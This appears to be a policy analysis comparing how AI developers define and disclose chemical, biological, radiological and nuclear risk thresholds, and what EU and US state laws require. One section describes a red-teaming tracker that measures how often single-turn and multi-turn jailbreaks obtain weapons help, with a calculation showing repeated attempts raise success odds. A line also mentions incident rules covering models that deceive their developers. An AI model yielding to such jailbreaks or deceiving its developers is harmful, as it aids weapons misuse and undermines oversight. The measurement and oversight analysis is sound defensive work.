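| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | CB-1, CB-2 | For Mythos 5.1, separate expert ratings, but automated tests in biology only |
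| Google | All four | Tracked and critical levels | For Gemini 3 Pro, a finding for each domain; for the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alert, none |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Moderate or lower, High, Critical | Promised "for each risk domain", with chemical and biological counted as one |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological | High, Critical | For GPT-5.5, one joint heading |

The Meta row comes from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy. Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report", its name for a system card, with each new frontier model. It announced the first report, for Muse Spark, together with the framework. The framework treats chemical and biological weapons as a single risk domain, so Meta could keep its promise by reporting one combined result for both.

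Amazon has published the most complete set of domain results, but in a research paper that does not name the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. None of the twelve is Chinese, so the paper does not help readers compare a Chinese model's rating with an American one's.

### Similar labels for different dangers

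Anthropic and Meta both use the labels CB 1 and CB 2, with or without a hyphen, but define them differently. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones, while Meta classifies weapons by how much harm they do and attackers by how skilled they are. Meta also has a third category, CB 3, for novel weapons. The table includes Google's critical level for comparison.

| Threshold or outcome | Domains | Weapon or harm | Attacker | What the model does |
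|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Chemical, biological | Known, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with basic technical training | Significantly helps |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Chemical, biological | Novel, as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | A well-resourced team | Substitutes for scarce experts |
| Meta CB 1 | Chemical, biological | Known, medium impact | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Substantially contributes |
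| Meta CB 2 | Chemical, biological | High impact, equivalent to known agents | A well-resourced, highly skilled group | Substantially contributes |
| Meta CB 3 | Biological | High impact, with novel capabilities | A skilled group with extensive resources | Substantially contributes |
| Google critical level | All four | Harm "at severe scale" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Adds to expected harm |

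Anthropic's CB-2 is therefore closest to Meta's CB 3. Someone who matched the labels by number would compare Anthropic's judgment on novel weapons with Meta's judgment on weapons equivalent to existing ones.

Some companies' schemes cover dangers that others leave out. Suppose a model could help a well-funded group of experts produce a known, highly destructive agent, but was of little use to anyone else. Meta's CB 2 covers this case. Anthropic's two thresholds, read strictly, do not, because the attackers have more than basic training and the weapon is not novel. OpenAI rated o1 "Medium" for nearly this kind of help. In practice, a model that useful to experts would probably help less trained people too, so Anthropic might well catch it under CB-1.

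Meta's CB 3 is explicitly limited to biology. Anthropic's CB-2 includes chemical weapons by name, but according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic harm" refers in particular to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which a chemical weapon could hardly cause. The two companies' top categories may therefore cover almost the same dangers despite their different labels.

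The footnote also affects how much it matters that there is little chemical evidence. If hardly any chemical weapon could meet the definition, ratings from three chemists may be enough to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But "below CB-2" would then give readers little information about chemistry, because a model could help design a new nerve agent able to kill thousands of people and still be below the threshold.

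Anthropic's other footnotes make CB-2 more precise than most thresholds. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The "small number" of world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit could be in the hundreds.

### The words "High" and "Critical"

Meta uses CB 1, 2 and 3 as names for outcomes it wants to prevent, not as ratings of a model, and each outcome comes with one or two threat scenarios. The model gets an overall level, which is "High" if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. These include cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as well as chemical and biological weapons. "High" alone does not show whether the danger concerns weapons or hacking, so a reader would have to look for the reason in the preparedness report.

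Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have all used the rating "High", but they mean different things by it, so a table listing it for all three would be accurate but almost useless for comparing them. Meta rates a model "Critical" if the danger arises while the model is still in development, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release. The difference between Meta's "High" and "Critical" therefore depends partly on when the danger arises and whether Meta can control it. OpenAI uses the same two words for levels of capability. Microsoft's "High" covered two very different kinds of attacker.

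Meta sometimes publishes a model's weights, after which it can no longer control how people use the model. It therefore assesses models in their "plausible deployment contexts". The same model could in principle rate "High" if Meta released the weights and lower if Meta kept them on its own servers.

Developers also measure a model's help against different baselines. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if an attacker could not achieve it using existing tools without general-purpose AI. An attacker without general-purpose AI is worse off than one with a 2023 model, so the same new model would seem to add more by Meta's baseline than by Anthropic's.

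Developers can also mean different things when they say a model has "reached" a capability threshold. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, without having established that they do. Another company might wait for proof. Anthropic's models could then look more dangerous than a competitor's only because Anthropic is more careful.

### Anthropic drops radiological and nuclear weapons

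In the policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic set thresholds for all four CBRN domains. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and limited the thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, note that the new policy does not explain why Anthropic removed the radiological and nuclear thresholds. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons for the rewrite at length when it announced the new policy, but did not mention the two missing domains.

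If the suggestion is right, radiological risks probably get less attention because a dirty bomb would kill relatively few people, and nuclear risks because no AI model can supply the fissile material for a weapon. These are reasonable grounds for giving the two domains less attention, but they don't show that a model would be of no help in either.

In Amazon's uplift study, only the radiological result crossed the limits. A company that rated only chemical and biological weapons would have truthfully published "below the threshold" for the same model. However, Amazon's scenario involved 100 or more casualties, far fewer than Anthropic's thresholds are meant to cover, so Anthropic could accept the finding and still leave radiological weapons out of a policy on catastrophic risk.

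Removing the radiological and nuclear thresholds affects a rating more if the model was likely to cross them. In the invented example used earlier, the chance that a model had crossed at least one of four independent thresholds was about 46%. Without those two, it is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80, or 44%. If the radiological figure had been 40% instead of 2%, the chance would have been about 67%, and removing the two thresholds would have cut it to the same 44%. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because Anthropic never published its radiological and nuclear results.

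Anthropic had described its safeguards in the same broad terms. Its October 2024 plans, which are still in its online version history (Anthropic, 2026), were for safeguards aimed particularly at CBRN misuse. In the February 2026 announcement, Anthropic described the resulting standard as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons", which is probably an accurate description of what the company built. A reader who had seen only the earlier description could reasonably have expected equal protection in all four domains.

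Testing in a domain may continue after the domain is removed from the policy. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, could keep evaluating Anthropic's models without a nuclear threshold in the policy. The current policy also has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields such as energy and weapons development, which could in theory include nuclear work, but Anthropic currently evaluates only research on AI itself for that threshold.

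### The new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" on 26 May 2026, a change The Next Web reported in August. The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, is still "significantly help". A model can now give a great deal of help with a novel weapon without crossing the threshold, although the same degree of help with a known weapon would meet CB-1.

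The change of wording could have decided the rating of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the following month. Anthropic said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the old wording, that would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, though it may not have been quite enough, since the statement does not specify novel weapons or the scale of harm.

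A chart of Anthropic's ratings would show only "below CB-2" for the models before and after the threshold changed. Yet Anthropic found the judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, even though the new threshold was apparently harder to reach. Mythos 5 was therefore probably considerably more capable than those models, despite having the same rating.

There is a good case for the new wording. Anthropic says in its changelog that it wanted the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The old phrase, "significantly help", is so vague that almost any capable model might qualify, and a threshold that every new model crosses no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Testers can also compare a model with a human specialist more easily than they can decide whether its help is significant.

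The new wording may also miss some dangers, as Mowshowitz fears. For example, a model that doesn't match a world-leading specialist might still let an ordinary team try many more designs. That team could succeed, but the new threshold seems to cover this case only if the result is equivalent to recruiting the specialist.

Anthropic could have made its ratings comparable by judging one model under both the old and new wordings of the threshold. If Mythos 5 had been "above" under the old wording and "below" under the new one, readers would have known that the change in definition accounted for the difference. If it had been "below" under both, they could have treated the earlier and later ratings as one series. Statistical agencies similarly publish both versions of a price index for an overlapping period when they change how they calculate it.

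### What a company must do after crossing a threshold

A rating's meaning can also change when the consequences of crossing the threshold change. Before February 2026, Anthropic had in effect promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thought this created a perverse incentive not to declare a higher level, since doing so could lead to very expensive measures or a pause.

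When a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic now commits to less than it did before. It must apply its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations with policymakers. Protection against states stealing model weights is only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had already restricted more biology uses for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 while rating both below CB-2, so rating them above it might not have changed much for users.

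The newer ratings arguably deserve more trust, because Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. But a threshold with mild consequences might also get less careful attention inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges something similar in its card for Mythos 5.1, which says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when safeguards are already in place. For example, Anthropic has treated successive models as having reached CB-1, so that rating no longer shows whether the models are getting better at helping with known weapons.

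The consequences of a rating also differ between companies. Meta may release a "High" model only after validating safeguards that reduce its risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore have different reasons to prefer one rating over another.

### How domain results can repair a series

OpenAI has also narrowed its category. It rated o1 for CBRN as a whole in December 2024 but rated later models only for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI published the chemical and biological part of o1's rating separately from the radiological and nuclear part, so readers can compare the first part with the later ratings. The results are still only partly comparable because the levels also changed, and o1's "Medium" has no obvious equivalent in a judgment about whether a model has reached "High".

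The same approach works for Claude Opus 4 because all the evidence Anthropic published for its CBRN decision was biological, and the wording of the threshold was close to that of CB-1 today. A reader can compare the Opus 4 decision with later CB-1 ratings as judgments about biology. Anthropic published no evidence for that decision on chemical, radiological or nuclear risk, so those domains have no starting point for comparison.

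Readers cannot do this for Google's alert on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because Google named no domain.

### Test scores over time

Test scores can also be hard to compare over time, because the tests change as well as the definitions. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology benchmark that includes images so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so the models' order reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, because they are only a few hundredths. But someone who compared an old score for one model with a new score for another could see progress or decline where there was neither.

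Anthropic intends to drop its test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past DNA sellers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Removing a misleading test is sensible, but it ends another series of results that could be compared over time.

Other tests stop being informative because models have become too good at them. The average score on Anthropic's two long virology tasks rose from 0.775 for Opus 4 to 0.84 for Mythos 5.1, which seems little for sixteen months of rapid progress. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets the scores. It treated a score above 0.80 as a sign that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but now calls the same score "notable".

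Anthropic said in its February announcement that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because they are too easy. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

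Exercises with human participants are even harder to compare. In the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, 78% of participants thought the task impossible without the model, compared with 81% and 88% in the two Mythos 5.2 scenarios that Mowshowitz quotes. The increase may not reflect a more capable model, because the tasks were different and the earlier exercise had only nine participants. If one more of them had agreed with the majority, its figure would have been 89%, higher than both later ones.

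### Putting every model through the same test

An index compiled from companies' own reports can't remove these differences. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, for example, kept the companies' broad "CBRN" labels.

A common test avoids this problem because one organisation gives every model the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 54 models and scores chemical and biological weapons separately. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, tries to jailbreak each one, in a single message or over a longer conversation, to get help with such weapons. It draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. The score is the chance that an attack succeeds on one attempt, so lower is better. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

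| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Separate scores for chemistry and biology show differences that a joint score would hide. Attacks on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often as attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, but only about twice as often in biology. Averaging the two domains would give a ratio of 2.8, which is wrong for both. OpenAI can also see that Astra's biological safeguards fail about twice as often as its chemical ones. Gemini's success rates for attacks in the two domains are so close that the difference may be due to chance.

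Low percentages can give too much comfort, because an attacker may try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success after 50 attempts would be about 51% for chemical attacks on Astra and 77% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, it would be about 95% and 96%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which raises the chance, and a developer may notice the attempts and close the account, which lowers it. The calculation still shows that two models with quite different scores can both be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

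These scores measure safeguards, not capability, although Gray Swan introduces the tracker as a test for "harmful capabilities". A model with almost no ability in chemistry could fail against every attack and still be far less dangerous than one that resisted 99% of attacks but had the skill of a leading chemist. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, could get very different scores in biology.

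Readers can't use the tracker to check whether a developer was right to rate a model below CB-2 or "High", because those ratings are about what the model could do. They can use it to help assess claims like Anthropic's that the remaining risk is low because of safeguards. A separate biological score is much more useful here than a joint one, because Anthropic's extra restrictions apply to biology.

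The tracker lists no radiological or nuclear risk area. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not rate those domains in their current categories either. Public evidence about these domains comes mainly from Google's reports and occasional research such as Amazon's.

Ratings would be easier to compare if developers used a common test of capability, and virology is the field closest to having one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all reported scores on SecureBio's virology test, but they used different versions of it. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 points lower on the harder version. Unless one organisation ran the same version on both models, a gap of that size between two companies' models could come entirely from the choice of version.

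## What do disclosure laws require, and what would regulators need by domain?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all treat CBRN weapons as one category in their rules for frontier AI. A developer could probably satisfy any of the four with a single conclusion about CBRN risk. The EU comes closest to requiring results by domain, because developers who sign its code of practice must send the regulator all their relevant test results as well as the conclusion. In the American states, how much detail a developer must disclose depends mostly on what it promised in its own safety framework.

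### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter.

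CBRN is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category includes accidents as well as attacks, and covers weapons from design to use.

For each of these risks, a developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One set of tiers for all four CBRN domains would meet this requirement. The developer must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate can be as brief as "moderate" or "critical".

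The model report contains much more. Developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time a model goes on sale. It must include every test result that helps explain the risk, a comparison of the model's scores with human scores, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a developer tests chemistry and biology separately, the AI Office will therefore receive separate results, even if the developer draws one conclusion from them.

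The Code requires "appropriate" risk scenarios and evaluators who know the subject, but it does not expressly require a test in each domain. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a CBRN risk assessment is not appropriate if it ignores chemistry. A developer might reply that a short argument is enough for some domains, for instance that a model cannot supply the fissile material for a nuclear weapon.

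A developer can skip some of the Code's requirements, including outside testing, if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. This works almost like a domain rule, because a lower biology score can't make up for a much higher chemistry score. But it only helps if the developer has a chemistry benchmark.

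The Code also requires a developer to estimate, for each risk, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts are relevant to near-threshold results, but a developer could give a single date for CBRN, and the AI Office could not tell from it which domain was close to a threshold. If the developer foresees that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead.

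The public gets far less than the AI Office. Developers have to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it need only describe the results at a high level. The AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security laws require it. This exception probably matters most for nuclear weapons, because an American company may not be allowed to give classified results to a European regulator.

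### Three American state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), from 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect in January 2027.

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. For weapons, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The resulting incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the definition joins the domains with "or", enough help in any one of them meets it, as under the any-domain rule.

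The legal threshold for harm is far lower than some companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events on the scale of COVID-19, which a dirty bomb or nerve agent could hardly match. Either could meet the legal threshold by injuring more than 50 people, and a dirty bomb in a city centre could plausibly meet it through contamination alone, by doing $1 billion of damage. The radiological attack in Amazon's uplift study, meant to cause at least 100 casualties, is roughly the kind of event these legislators had in mind.

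Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework and their results. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish a report, but it needs only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, so it may contain no CBRN finding.

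Because disclosures are tied to a company's framework, the framework largely determines how much readers learn about each domain. A company with one threshold for CBRN weapons probably needs to report only one result, while a company with four thresholds should summarise four. A company that left radiological weapons out of its framework would have a weaker case that it complies, because the framework must describe its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the legal definition of that risk names radiological weapons.

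A joint conclusion could also violate the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company tested only biology but wrote that its evaluations had found little CBRN risk, a prosecutor might call that misleading, although the laws protect good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Saying that it tested only biology would be much safer for the company and more useful to readers.

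Companies may redact published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This rule helps outsiders only if the company recorded results for individual domains, because a company that recorded only a joint conclusion would have no domain results to redact.

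### What goes to state officials

State offices receive limited information about weapons risks. Large developers must send them summaries, every three months by default, but these cover only catastrophic risks from the developers' internal use of their models. Many of those risks, such as a model evading its developer's oversight, don't involve weapons. For released models, officials mostly depend on the same transparency reports as the public.

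Internal use can still matter for CBRN risk. California does not count giving outsiders access to a model as deployment if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it, so testing by contractors may well fall under internal use. An official might want to know about such access because, for example, Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for almost a year without filters for biological weapons.

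The laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A test result near a threshold does not normally count as an incident, because most of the legal definitions require that someone has already been harmed. The exception covers models that deceive their developers.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". This clause applies only in emergencies, and it is the only one in the state laws that clearly depends on the domain, since a company would struggle to choose the right authority without knowing whether the danger is biological or chemical.

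| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | Would one CBRN conclusion be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The full model report, with all relevant test results | A high-level summary, where necessary | Yes, but the test results must accompany it |
| California | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Safety framework and transparency report | Probably, unless the company's framework separates the domains |
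| New York | The same as in California | The same as in California | Probably, but officials can add reporting requirements |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same in machine-readable form, plus an audit summary and redacted report | Probably, but an auditor can look behind it |

The three state laws are closely related. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. New York's wording is slightly stricter, though, because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

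Illinois adds a requirement for an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require one. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law's framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. In the engrossed bill, the version before final passage, the auditor could see unredacted copies of everything the company had published under the law.

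An auditor could therefore discover that a company had promised to assess chemical weapons and then tested only biology. But the auditor would not have to judge whether the model is dangerous in chemistry. The bill required expertise in frontier model safety and did not mention weapons specialists. A company whose framework promised only a joint CBRN assessment might pass its audit with very little evidence about chemical weapons.

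Official forms could fill some of these gaps. The filing page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists only two kinds of report, on critical safety incidents and on internal use, and does not break either down by domain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might draw on both the EU Code and California's law in a single document, but it is unofficial, so a company that copied it could not be sure of satisfying a regulator.

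### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's legal and voluntary commitments cover different domains. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with that law and other regulations. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy now has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

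The difference makes sense because the voluntary policy focuses on much larger catastrophes than California's law does. Anthropic could believe, without contradicting itself, that a dirty bomb matters for the law but not for the policy.

California's law ties the published results to the compliance framework, so the place to look for radiological and nuclear results is the transparency report for each new model, which may be part of the system card. The compliance framework describes how Anthropic tests and sorts models but does not report on individual models. Anthropic's announcement does not specify where results for these two domains will appear. If a card covered only chemistry and biology, a reader could fairly ask whether Anthropic had assessed the other two domains and where it had published the summary.

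The AI Office should find any relevant radiological and nuclear test results in the model report if the company follows the Code. California's emergency office would see those results only if they affected a summary on internal use. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has evaluated Anthropic's models, may know more than either office, but it is not the regulator under any of these laws.

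Securities filings are less likely to include domain-specific findings. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about material risks to its business. A CBRN finding could qualify if it might delay a product or lead to lawsuits, but the company could describe that risk without naming the domain.

A company would find it harder to drop a domain quietly from its compliance framework than from a voluntary policy. Under all three state laws, large developers must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. The EU Code also requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed. Anthropic gave no such explanation when it dropped two domains from its voluntary policy.

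The commitments in a compliance framework are also enforceable. New York can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a company promises to assess all four domains, officials have a legal basis for asking about each one, even though the law doesn't require four separate ratings.

### Which agencies act on each domain

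The offices that receive these filings do not specialise in weapons. The AI Office regulates AI, California's filing page belongs to a cybersecurity centre, New York's new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois uses its emergency management and homeland security agency. Most of them would need help from an agency with expertise in the relevant domain to act on a serious finding.

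| Domain | International body or treaty | Main US agencies for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants | The Commerce Department collects declarations from chemical companies |
| Biological | The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens |
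| Radiological | The International Atomic Energy Agency advises states on protecting radioactive sources | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many states license those sources |
| Nuclear | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material | The NNSA secures nuclear material and has helped to test AI models |

The FBI investigates attempted attacks in all four domains, so it could use a single warning covering all four more easily than the agencies that control materials and laboratories could.

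The nuclear domain has the clearest example of a specialist agency working directly with an AI company. Anthropic and the NNSA developed a classifier, software that flags conversations about possible nuclear misuse. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic already uses the classifier on conversations with Claude, and that early data suggest it works well. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the agency too.

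Relying on one agency also makes testing easier to interrupt. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology immediately. Such an order could interrupt nuclear testing without affecting a company's biological tests. The company might then keep publishing the same CBRN rating with much less evidence for the nuclear part. If its filing listed who had tested each domain, officials would see the change immediately.

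### The same filing with two different causes

In a hypothetical example, a developer lets several thousand contractors test an unreleased model. In its quarterly summary to California, the developer writes, "The model is near our CBRN threshold. We have found no misuse." The model's highest score is 0.90 on the scale used earlier, where 1 is the threshold.

Suppose first that the 0.90 score is in chemistry, where the developer's models have been improving by 0.01 a month. At that rate, they would reach the threshold in about ten months. By the next quarterly summary, the score would be only about 0.93.

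If the 0.90 is in biology, where the models improve by 0.04 a month, they would reach the threshold in two and a half months and score about 1.02 by the next summary. California's emergency office could receive a rating of "near" in one filing and "above" in the next, with no warning in between.

| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the threshold | About 10 months | About 2.5 months |
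| First state office to consult | Hazardous-materials specialists in the emergency office | The Department of Public Health |
| What that office could do | Check that response teams and hospitals have detectors and antidotes | Ask laboratories and hospitals to watch for unusual illness |
| Federal agencies to contact | The FBI, which can ask chemical suppliers about suspicious orders | The CDC, which can help state laboratories identify rare diseases |
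| What to ask the developer | Which contractors have access, and whether filters cover chemistry | The same for biology, and whether it will pause access until its next tests |

If the risk was in chemistry, the emergency office could begin with its own staff and ask the developer for more detail before the next filing. If the risk was in biology, calling the health department the same week would be sensible. An official who knew only that the model was "near the CBRN threshold" would have to guess, consult everyone, or wait. Waiting would be the easiest choice, but it would probably be the worst one if the risk was in biology.

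California's officials might also be unsure whom they could tell. The law lets the emergency office share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but it gives no such explicit permission for the summaries on internal use and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. A health official might qualify, but someone would have to decide that while the model kept improving.

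New York's office would have less trouble because it may send these summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, but it would still need to know the domain to choose which body should receive them. The EU's AI Office could look up the separate test results in the developer's latest model report, if the developer had filed one for this model and tested both domains.

### The case for one CBRN category

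One good reason to keep CBRN as a single legal category is that some dangers don't fit into one domain. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties because it is a toxic chemical that a living thing produces. If companies filed separate chemical and biological reports with separate agencies, each team might assume the other had dealt with toxins. A joint category also makes it harder for a company to argue that a danger isn't covered.

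A single office can also assess how risks add up across domains. Four agencies that each saw a modest chance of a model crossing a threshold in their own domain might all do nothing, even if the combined chance was large. A single office could also notice skills useful in several domains, such as planning a long project or finding suppliers.

Anthropic argues that transparency laws should set flexible minimum standards and avoid fixing technical methods that may soon be outdated. This is a strong argument against writing particular chemistry tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against asking companies which domain a result concerns, because the four domains won't go out of date as the tests do.

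Separate conclusions for each CBRN domain would add only modest paperwork. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Under the Code, developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. If each company had one such model, the AI Office would receive 10 to 30 updates a year. With a conclusion for each of the four domains, the office would have 40 to 120 short findings to read, which a small team could manage.

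New tests would cost far more than new paperwork. Amazon needed 527 participants to study one model in four domains, and few companies could repeat that for every release. Regulators who demanded equal testing in every domain might get four shallow studies instead of one good one. They could avoid this by accepting "not tested" if the company gave a reason.

Regulators could keep the joint category and ask for one line about each domain beneath it. An invented filing might look like this:

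| Domain | Who assessed it | Result | Change since the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Company and outside experts | Cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold | Closer |
| Biological | Company, with a human uplift trial | Below | Slightly closer |
| Radiological | Nobody | Not tested; last tested two models ago | Unknown |
| Nuclear | Government agency | Held by the agency | Held by the agency |
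| **CBRN overall** | | **Near the threshold** | **Closer** |

An official could read this in a minute and know to call a chemical weapons specialist, ask why the company had stopped testing radiological risks, and contact the nuclear agency for its result. The overall rating would still trigger whatever safeguards the company's framework required. None of the entries includes a test question or a model's answer.

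In at least two of the four jurisdictions, officials could introduce such a table without amending the law. New York's office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that make AI safer or more transparent. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter have urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance, and the office could recommend the format there. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries, so a standard field for each domain would let its officials compare companies automatically. California legislators encouraged developers to disclose more than the law requires, and a company could start filing the extra lines voluntarily.

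## How can domain results be reported without helping attackers?

A developer can usually name the domain behind a finding, and say roughly how close the model is to the threshold, without helping someone build a weapon. Test questions, model answers and ways around the safeguards would help an attacker far more, and the developer can keep them private. The hardest case is an unexpected finding that the developer has not yet dealt with, because then even naming the domain could help an attacker.

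### Would naming the domain direct attackers to it?

Anthropic defines an information hazard as knowledge that could cause harm simply by existing or becoming public. An attention hazard is publicity that makes a dangerous idea more prominent, even without giving instructions. Naming a domain is mainly an attention hazard. Someone who read that a model was close to a threshold in chemistry would still have to get past its safeguards, but might stop wasting time on other kinds of weapon.

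The industry's own guidance treats the domain as public information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts what developers learn from biological tests by who should see it:

| Who should see it | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | The domain, general methods, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
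| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
| Only those who need it to deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum lets developers withhold the sub-domain, such as virology, if the results make it sensitive. It also accepts that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold may publish little more than an overall risk level. But its brief covers only biology, so readers would still know which domain that level applied to. A company that publishes only a joint CBRN level therefore discloses less than the Forum's most cautious example.

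In the STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues draw a similar line. They give three examples of hazardous information: detailed advice on acquiring weapons, detailed advice on critical steps of an attack, and details of specific pathogens that are not widely known. The name of a domain is not among them. They also show how a fictional developer could publish a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the modification and the steps of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, how long the missing passages are, and that the question is about average difficulty for the test.

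Concealing that a result concerns biology would achieve very little. Anthropic has said publicly that it concentrated on biological weapons first. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some attackers had evidently already considered it.

A radiological finding would be more surprising, and so more useful to both attackers and defenders. Amazon published one without naming the model, and only after retraining it. This fits the Forum's advice to avoid drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, and to share a weakness more widely only after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. A system card has to name its model, but the developer can fix the problem before disclosing the domain.

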